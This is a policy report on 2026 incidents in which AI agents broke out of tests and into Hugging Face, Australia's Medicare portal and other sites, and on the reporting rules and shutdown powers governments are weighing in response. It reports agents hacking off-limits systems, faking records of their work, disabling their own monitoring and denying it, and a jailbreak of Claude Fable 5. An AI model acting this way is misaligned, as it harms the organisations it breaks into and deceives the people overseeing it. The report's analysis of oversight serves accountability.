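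Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as signs that the company had both missed and failed to act on. The difference between missing a sign and failing to act on it matters for OpenAI's proposed remedy, a system that reads the models' chains of thought and alerts staff to dangerous behaviour. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That may be right, but alerts had also reached staff on 27 June and 5 July, and the tests continued. The detector may therefore matter less than OpenAI's new rule, under which staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

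### Why Hugging Face knew first

Detection was easier for Hugging Face because nobody should have been hacking its production systems. It used an AI model to sort through security data, and a combination of suspicious signals exposed the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, correctly identified the attacker as a system of autonomous agents, but the company did not know which model the agents used or who was running them.

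OpenAI discovered its part in the breach almost by chance. The alert of 19 July concerned the agents' new attack on OpenAI's systems, and staff at first saw no connection with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server, so they might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI even if the agents had stopped on 13 July.

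To understand the attack, Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading models that companies offer over the internet, but their filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. It says the analysis took hours instead of days, and that none of the stolen passwords in the records had to leave its systems.

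Fortune reported that the choice attracted a lot of attention, partly because American models had carried out the attack and filters on American models had then hindered Hugging Face. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against such filters, and advised other companies to have a model ready on their own machines before an incident. METR later ran into similar filters during its investigation, and OpenAI gave it a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without them. Developers could arrange such access for trusted defenders in advance, since a company under attack cannot wait days for approval.

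### Test breaches at other companies

The three break-ins by Anthropic's models began with a simpler mistake, an incorrect setting that left their test environment connected to the internet. Misconfigured tests were also the stated cause of breaches at Meta and Google. But OpenAI's agents had to find and exploit new flaws to get out.

A wrong setting explains how a model reached a real company's systems, but only partly why it attacked them. A model told to hack a simulated target might not realise that the target it has reached is real. But many of OpenAI's agents acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was off limits, so they had less of an excuse.

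Models have also tried to contact outside systems during properly isolated tests. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that in October the AI company Cohere said Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test.

### Pauses and a shelved release

After stopping the research model in July, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had also paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

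On 20 September another agent escaped during a training session. Five days later OpenAI announced a wider pause in training and evaluating its most advanced models. The same day, it disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, as Global News reported in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

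The September pause has probably ended. According to Infobae, California alleges in its lawsuit that the pause lasted only five days and that work had resumed by 1 October. No court has tested the claim, and OpenAI does not appear to have announced that the pause is over or explained why it was safe to resume. The business site Inc. Russia (2026) mentions reports that preparations for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, are behind schedule, which also suggests that OpenAI is developing new models again.

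### More incidents come to light

According to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI began publishing incidents under a new disclosure framework in September, starting with six. In October it disclosed four more, involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) noted that OpenAI had rated two of them critical but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened. The same month, OpenAI said that its agents had weakened internal monitoring systems while carrying out tasks, and that one had then denied it (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, ABC News, 2026).

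These disclosures may be the result of OpenAI searching its records more thoroughly rather than its agents behaving worse. They also show that July was not the only time OpenAI learned late what its agents had done.

In a lawsuit of 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times in testing and had made only 27 of the cases public. According to Inc. Russia, he also alleges that OpenAI notified dozens of organisations that its agents had got into their systems, in most cases without the public hearing of it. Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its safety measures, and wants a court to order changes to its testing.

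OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed report, paid attention to an industry-wide problem and notified the affected organisations. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that "every major AI lab" had identified. That complaint may be fair, but it does not address the claim that about two-thirds of the known cases were still secret.

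Outside investigators may be able to check more of this in future. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to investigate the causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether a developer's remedies would work. Its August investigation did not cover those questions. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the July attack "a major warning shot" in a personal article in Planned Obsolescence.

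In November OpenAI announced a trial that gives METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will look for signs that models sabotage work or hide their behaviour. It can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can still withhold material to protect its security or intellectual property.

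## An OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal, and the duty to report

About three weeks before the Hugging Face breach, another OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent did little damage, but the Australian government didn't learn of the breach until OpenAI reported it nearly three months later.

OpenAI was testing the agent by having it research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, says the agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics agency. It then turned to the Medicare portal, where researchers look up totals for health spending and drug subsidies. When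 the portal blocked some of the agent's requests, it exploited a flaw to get around the block.

American reports date the breach to 18 June 2026, but it was already early on 19 June in Australia. The table uses Australian dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
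| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

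OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to discover the breach and at least another 29 to report it. After the Hugging Face attack, it searched old records for misbehaviour and found the breach. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts". HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, about a week before OpenAI formally told the government. It is not clear whether Altman knew about the breach then.

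The government was also slow. OpenAI had written to an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody noticed the email for 35 and a half hours. Staff then spent four days confirming the flaw. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which had the most obvious expertise, did not hear about it until 19 September, nine days after the email arrived.

### What the investigations found

OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or passwords, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. Services Australia rated the impact low and checked OpenAI's account against its own logs.

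Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Albanese also announced a forensic investigation, with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency. The government does not appear to have published the investigation's findings, so the public must rely mainly on OpenAI's description and ministers' assurances, although Services Australia independently confirmed that the flaw existed.

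Marles said the agent's contact with three other government sites, including the statistics agency's, appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. That is hard to reconcile with the agent's attempt to access the statistics agency's non-public data. A failed attempt would have yielded only public information, but it would not have been normal use. By the October hearing, the number of affected federal and state sites had risen to at least five, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

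At that hearing OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to parliament's joint committee on AI and agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said the company had used that inbox because staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". The committee does not appear to have published any conclusions yet.

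A separate government review led to 18 recommendations, which Albanese released and accepted on 10 November. He withheld the full report, apparently for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Nobody has faced charges. HeadTopics reports that the federal police told the parliamentary inquiry they had not opened an investigation because they had received no formal report of a crime. It also reports that the agent broke no current law, but no court has considered the question. Australia bans computer intrusion, but the main offences require a person who knew the access was unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the access. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, wants to rule out the argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

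### A government that had to be told

Australia shut down its portal within hours of confirming the flaw, but it had no similar power over the agent. It could not read OpenAI's records or stop the company from using the model again. To learn more, the Signals Directorate had to arrange a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco, which it scheduled for five days later.

Services Australia could not control publicity either. On 18 September a member of the minister's staff saw news that OpenAI had disclosed six other incidents and worried that it might disclose the Medicare breach next. The agency's security chief planned to ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement, but he could not require it to comply.

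Australia has some leverage because it can make rules for companies that want to do business there. But its government also wants American AI companies to invest in the country, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) points out. Such rules also help little when the government hasn't heard about an incident. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and many of them may also have been unaware until then.

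### Whose agent was it?

An organisation that notices strange traffic usually sees little more than the requests, their timing and the computers that sent them. Those computers may belong to a cloud company with thousands of customers. An AI developer can compare the requests with its records of what its agents did, but outsiders have to infer the source from patterns of behaviour.

The US government sites in OpenAI's disclosure of 25 September included those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to an Associated Press timeline carried by Boston 25 News. There is no real doubt that the agents were OpenAI's. The company said they had read publicly available information and that it had found no sign of a compromise, but outsiders have only its word for this.

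On the same day, Transluce, a research laboratory that evaluates AI systems, described an unsuccessful attempt by AI agents to hack the website of the US Education Department's civil rights office. The agents appeared to come from OpenAI, though this was an informed outsider's inference.

The evidence is weaker in Canada. Transluce found that agents had made crude and apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. The tactics resembled those of agents Transluce had already linked to OpenAI, but it did "not confidently attribute" these attempts to the company. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had briefed Canadian officials. The Canadian government said there was no sign that anyone had compromised its systems. The government received Transluce's report on 28 September, four months after the first attempt.

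Attribution was simplest in the Philadelphia case, because the developer reported its own model. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model submitted a tip through a police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. Anthropic disclosed this 83 days later, on 9 October. Until then, anyone who saw the tip would have had little reason to suspect an AI company, since people send false tips too.

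Across these cases, the attribution is firm only where the developer confirmed it. A law that relied on victims to report such incidents would therefore miss many of them.

### Which laws require a report

Several laws now require developers to report some incidents. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how their developers can comply. Australia has no reporting law specifically for AI. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* describes the country's data-breach scheme, which applies to organisations that hold personal information.

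| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of weights; catastrophic harm; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police | $1 million per violation |
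| New York, RAISE Act | Largely as in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of fundamental-rights law | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
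| EU code of practice | As in the Act, with a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | The AI Office | None of its own |
| Australia, data-breach scheme | Exposure of personal information that is likely to cause serious harm | 30 days to assess the breach, then notice as soon as practicable | The people affected and the privacy regulator | A$50 million or more for a company's serious breach |
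| Australia, planned AI law | Misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, under consideration | Not set | The government | Not set |

None of the rules in force clearly required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach to anyone.

SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report the breach only if it caused an injury or catastrophic harm, or involved a model deceiving OpenAI in a way that showed a greater catastrophic risk. Nothing published suggests that any of these happened. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came closer to meeting the last condition, since some of them faked records of their work. If the breach had qualified, and OpenAI discovered it on 12 August, its report would have been due on 27 August, two weeks before it wrote to Services Australia. But the report would have gone to California's emergency office, and SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia.

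The RAISE Act was not yet in force. If it had been, its reporting deadline would have fallen on 15 August, but the breach probably would not have met the Act's test of harm.

The EU's rules are harder to apply. The harm fell short of the AI Act's definition, and the Act largely exempts pre-release research and testing. The code's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches is more relevant. If OpenAI, which has signed the code, had considered this a serious breach by a model the code covers, it would have had to report it to the AI Office by 17 August. A low-impact intrusion by an unreleased model probably does not meet those conditions, and here too the report would have gone to the EU rather than the Australian government.

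Under Australia's data-breach scheme, the duty to report would have fallen on Services Australia, because it held the data, and only if the agent had reached personal information. Operators of critical infrastructure must report serious cyber incidents within 12 or 72 hours, but that duty also falls on the victim, and a victim cannot report an attack it has not noticed.

The American and European deadlines also start only once the developer knows about an incident, so they would not have shortened the first 54 days, though better monitoring might have. Kwon told the October hearing that OpenAI now watches models in real time during tests and raises an alarm if they use the internet in ways they should not. He said this had let the company warn the New South Wales government of another hack within 48 hours.

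### What Australia plans

Reports of the November announcement differ on how much Australia has decided. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* says AI companies will have to report immediately when their models go rogue. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no new duty and set no start date. The reports differ because CNA describes what ministers promised, while EconoTimes describes what the review recommended. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the key recommendation, that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting".

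The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led the review, and its *Terms of Reference* had asked for advice on what should trigger a report and where it should go. The recommendation suggests covering misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents, even when nobody is injured. On that basis, OpenAI would have had to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach, though the deadline is not yet known. Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether the breach would have violated the proposed laws.

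The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. A new regulator could penalise companies that fail to report quickly or refuse independent checks of their models. Officials will also consider a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model causes harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable because he thinks the companies are too rich for fines to matter. The penalties in the table give his argument some support. OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day on its search for past incidents, so it spends more in two days than SB 53's maximum fine for one violation.

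### How much to report, and how soon

The best argument for reporting quickly is that it lets the victim fix the flaw. The Medicare portal remained open to attack for 88 days after the agent got in, and OpenAI knew about the flaw for at least 34 of those days. Anyone else who found it in that time could have used it. Kwon conceded at the hearing that it was better "to inform even with partial information". He also said OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure because it would set clear expectations.

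Publishing a report of an incident can help attackers, especially if it describes a flaw that other organisations have not yet fixed. Burke said the usual time between the discovery of a flaw and its first use in an attack had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. If that is right, a public warning before the repair would be dangerous, but staying silent is also dangerous because attackers can use their own models to search for the same flaw. A developer can avoid most of this risk by telling the victim privately first and the public after the repair. This is roughly what happened in September, when the portal went offline nine days before Albanese's announcement.

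A low threshold could also overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. OpenAI's search covered billions of test and training runs, and a duty to report every unexpected action might produce more notices than anyone could read. Services Australia has struggled to handle its own incidents. It logged 11,413 privacy incidents in 2024–25, of which only 89 were serious enough to be notifiable, and between 2019 and 2025 it processed just 27 per cent of confirmed breaches on time. Notifying victims adds little to a regulator's workload, so developers could notify every organisation whose systems their agents entered without permission, and send regulators only the serious cases and a periodic summary of the rest. Developers would also need a staffed contact point in each country, since a 48-hour deadline achieves little if the email then waits a day and a half in a public inbox.

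Heavy penalties may discourage developers from looking for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records, and a company that never searches has nothing to report. The review recommended exploring legal protection for developers that promptly disclose incidents and near misses, modelled on Australian rules that restrict how officials may use what companies tell them about cyber attacks. This protection should encourage reporting, but a developer may still prefer not to search if it expects no one to notice. Requiring developers to monitor agents and keep their records would address this more directly, provided that someone outside the company can check the records.

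## The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, and other powers to stop a model

The Australian government had no power to stop OpenAI's agent, but the US government has much more power over American developers. In June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to take two of the world's most capable models offline in a single evening.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. The letter reached the company on Friday 12 June at 5.21 pm Washington time. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply.

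### What the directive required

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed an "is informed" letter. His department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses such letters to tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence to export a particular item. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic needed a licence to send either model out of the United States, transfer it between or within foreign countries, or release it to a "foreign person" inside the United States. Violations carried criminal and civil penalties, and the requirement would last until BIS sent another letter.

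According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the definition of a foreign person covers everyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident, as well as companies incorporated abroad. It therefore included Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, pointed out that this could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

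The letter did not order a complete shutdown, and American citizens could lawfully have kept using Fable 5. But Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed online.

### Who kept access to Mythos Preview

The order did not cover Mythos Preview, the version Anthropic had announced in April. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that about 200 organisations, including the US government, had received it, and that some could still use it a week after the order. Dragos, which protects industrial systems, and the network company Cisco confirmed this publicly.

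Anthropic had offered the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos before the order, and Agence Europe reported that the two sides were still discussing how to make that access secure. Constantin and heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* both say the order cut ENISA off, but it is not clear whether the agency was already using a model or had only been offered one. The reports also do not explain why ENISA could not use Mythos Preview, as Cisco did.

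The UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but it too lost access to Mythos, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*. The European Commission held talks with the White House about access, since Anthropic could no longer decide it alone (The Next Web, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*, 2026).

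### How access returned

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. The first was on 26 June, when he wrote in a letter that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter, which lifted the licence requirement for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. In a statement carried by MLex's *Anthropic cleared to redeploy Mythos 5 to certain US organizations* (2026), Anthropic said the organisations were American and "operate and defend critical infrastructure".

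On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls in a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). He based the decision on the risks "now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved partners, as it had been before the order.

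According to Reuters, cited by DW, Lutnick said in the letter that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to conditions, including looking for security problems proactively. Anthropic gave a longer list of commitments. It said it would give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, assign technical staff to work with the government's testers, report significant ways around its safeguards, and provide computing power for government research.

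Anthropic had also trained a new filter against the technique that prompted the order. The company says it blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. When the filter blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Harmless programming requests also get blocked more often than before.

### The evidence for the order

Officials gave several reasons for the order that do not fit together well. Lutnick's letter did not mention cybersecurity, according to Gizmodo. He relied partly on a rule about exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review notes that he did not say how those services might use the models, and that he applied the restriction to people from every country. An unnamed official gave a different reason in Axios' *Scoop* (2026),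 saying that the government first had to strengthen its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

Rozenshtein summarises the fullest public defence of the order, given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and he described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the government then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and imposed export controls only after the company refused.

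The partner was Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon therefore stood to lose money from a shutdown, which makes its warning more credible than a rival's would have been. Its researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic disputed that this was dangerous. On the evening of the order, it said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known. The statement did not mention the exploit code, which Anthropic described in its account of 30 June. By then it had tested other models on the same material. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested could write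 the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

If these results are right, the demonstration gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. But the results do not show whether the same technique would have worked on harder tasks that only Fable 5 could do. Anthropic says the demonstration exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. It also says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government does not appear to have published a technical assessment that would let outsiders check either side's claims.

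In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, answered questions about the order at a House hearing. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would not say whether Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had called the White House beforehand. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said. "It was based on our evaluation of the risks". When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job.

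### Senator Warner and the classified systems

On 11 June, the day before the order, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, made a more alarming claim about Mythos. He told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that within hours Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems", and attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. Warner was arguing for compulsory tests of advanced models before release.

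US intelligence agencies were working with Anthropic to test their own defences, so Mythos had not attacked the government. An official told the Associated Press that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. KIRO 7's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* gives this account and notes that the NSA declined to comment.

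A tester inside a classified network may quickly find an outdated program, but a foreign attacker could exploit it only after getting into that network, which has no direct connection to the internet. Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner in *The Economist*, later wrote that taking the remark literally would be a mistake. He thought the result must have depended on other tools and on very particular conditions, and regretted leaving out that caveat. IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) also urged caution, but advised organisations to isolate systems better and improve detection, because old and custom-built software is hard to modernise.

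The official's account is more plausible than Warner's, though both rest on statements about a secret test. What the official described is still serious, because defenders have little time to fix flaws that a model can find in hours. The test may help explain why the official who spoke to Axios wanted to strengthen government systems first, but nothing published shows that the test caused the order.

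More than 100 security specialists, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. They wrote that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that many of them already used other models for this work. Some needed these tools for their jobs and so had an interest in the outcome, but they were also well placed to compare the models.

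### An improvised order or a cautious one?

Ten days earlier, on 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system in which developers could give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion article, argued that the administration had then bypassed its own framework for "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had". Kessler confirmed at the hearing that BIS had not sought an interagency review, which he said the law did not require for this kind of letter. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies.

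Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, criticised the lack of intermediate remedies. The government could perhaps have asked Anthropic to block one kind of request while CAISI studied the jailbreak. According to Sacks, the government did ask for a fix and Anthropic refused. Anthropic's published statements do not directly answer this claim, which matters because a shutdown is easier to defend if the company had turned down a milder measure.

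Other critics said the order helped Anthropic's competitors. Rozenshtein reported that the government apparently had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Pete Hegseth, whose attempt to exclude Anthropic from the Pentagon was still in court, publicly celebrated the order. CEPA, a think tank focused on US-European relations, argued that the shutdown hurt defenders and let Chinese developers gain ground. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warned more generally that overly strict controls lead foreign buyers to seek alternatives, even inferior ones.

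Singling out Anthropic can be defended, however, because the company itself says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws more effectively than any other model. If Fable 5's safeguards were all that kept those abilities from the public, officials had reason to take even a small weakness in them seriously. They could not know immediately how much the jailbreak made possible, and every day of delay would have given attackers more time to use it. According to a Mondaq digest of Axios reporting, some allies of the president defended the order as the caution that frontier AI now requires. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis accepted that the order might reflect a legitimate security concern and rejected the idea that Washington had deliberately used a "kill switch" against Europe.

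This defence justifies a short pause better than it justifies Lutnick's order. An American criminal could lawfully have kept using Fable 5, while a French safety researcher at Anthropic could not. The order also covered Mythos 5, but a jailbreak of Fable 5's safeguards was little reason to take Mythos 5 from partners who already had a version with fewer safeguards. There is only circumstantial evidence that the administration wanted to help Anthropic's rivals, but there is strong evidence that it improvised.

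### Whether using a model counts as an export

Export law traditionally covers things that cross a border, such as a machine, a program or a technical drawing. It also covers "deemed exports", in which someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. A company that handed over model weights would probably be releasing technology, but a person who uses Fable 5 receives only its answers.

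The Harvard Law Review considers it a stretch to call that a release. BIS said in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology does not count as a release, and its rules treat ordinary cloud computing as a service. The government's best reply is that foreign developers could distil the model. But under the same rules, giving a finished program to a foreign person in the United States is not a deemed export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

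Rozenshtein found the government's legal position at least plausible. He suggested that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyber attack, might count as controlled technology. This would justify banning those answers more easily than banning the whole model. He also noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of American technology, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

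A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which gave a judge much less reason to rule on the challenge.

### Why this withdrawal worked

Anthropic complied within hours but said publicly that the order was wrong. It could take the models offline that quickly because customers used them over the internet and had no copies of the weights. Anthropic also offered Fable 5 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but the government could easily find those companies too, and they had strong reasons to obey American law.

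Central control also let Anthropic correct Fable 5 by adding its new filter for every user before bringing the model back. By contrast, the Pentagon needed about seven months to remove Claude from its own systems, where Anthropic could not switch it off.

The outcome would have been different if copies of the weights had been elsewhere:

- **Customers' own data centres.** Commerce would have had to find each customer and send it an order, then check that it had complied. Foreign customers might have refused.
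- **A thief.** An order to Anthropic would have stopped the legitimate service and left the stolen copy running. The thief could also have removed the safeguards, so a new filter would have made no difference.
- **The open internet.** Commerce would probably have had no effective remedy. Its rules largely exempt published software, and Reddie notes that nobody can practically contain open weights after publication.

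The June withdrawal could not erase what users had learned in the three days Fable 5 was public. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that reproduced Amazon's results, has open weights, so no government could have taken that ability away from everyone.

The order also worked because Anthropic chose to obey. If it had refused, the government could have prosecuted the company or asked a court to enforce the order, but the models might have stayed online in the meantime. Refusal was unlikely from a company with large offices in California and billions of dollars at stake, but it would be more likely from a developer abroad.

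### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93, it may require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model where "necessary and appropriate". Before it can require measures to reduce a risk, the Commission must also have evaluated the model and found a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk to the EU. An independent scientific panel can prompt an evaluation by sending a formal alert.

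The procedure gives developers more protection than Anthropic had in June. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may first hold a structured dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure, but the Commission can shorten this in an emergency. The developer can then challenge the measure in the EU's courts, which may suspend it while they hear the case. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a measure.

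The Commission can keep a model off the EU market but cannot shut it down elsewhere. A developer would find an EU ban easier to obey than Lutnick's order, because it can estimate a user's location, but not their nationality, from an internet address. Some users would get around the ban by disguising their location.

An American export order could also obstruct the Commission's work. Before June, its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, had said that once the enforcement powers began, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access", as IAPP reported. The AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model to evaluate it. But if the US government had forbidden foreign access at the same time, Anthropic would have had to break one law to obey the other.

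### The White House accord and the Frontier Act

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on what they called superintelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

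An auditor might persuade a board to withdraw a model, and a company that ignored its auditor would look bad if the public found out. The accord may therefore make a voluntary withdrawal more likely, but it gives nobody outside the company the power to order one. The government can still threaten to use other laws. Kessler told the House hearing in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's voluntary process.

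The table compares the June order with the Commission's powers and the accord.

| | Commerce Department letter | European Commission | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commerce Department | The Commission, through its AI Office | Each company |
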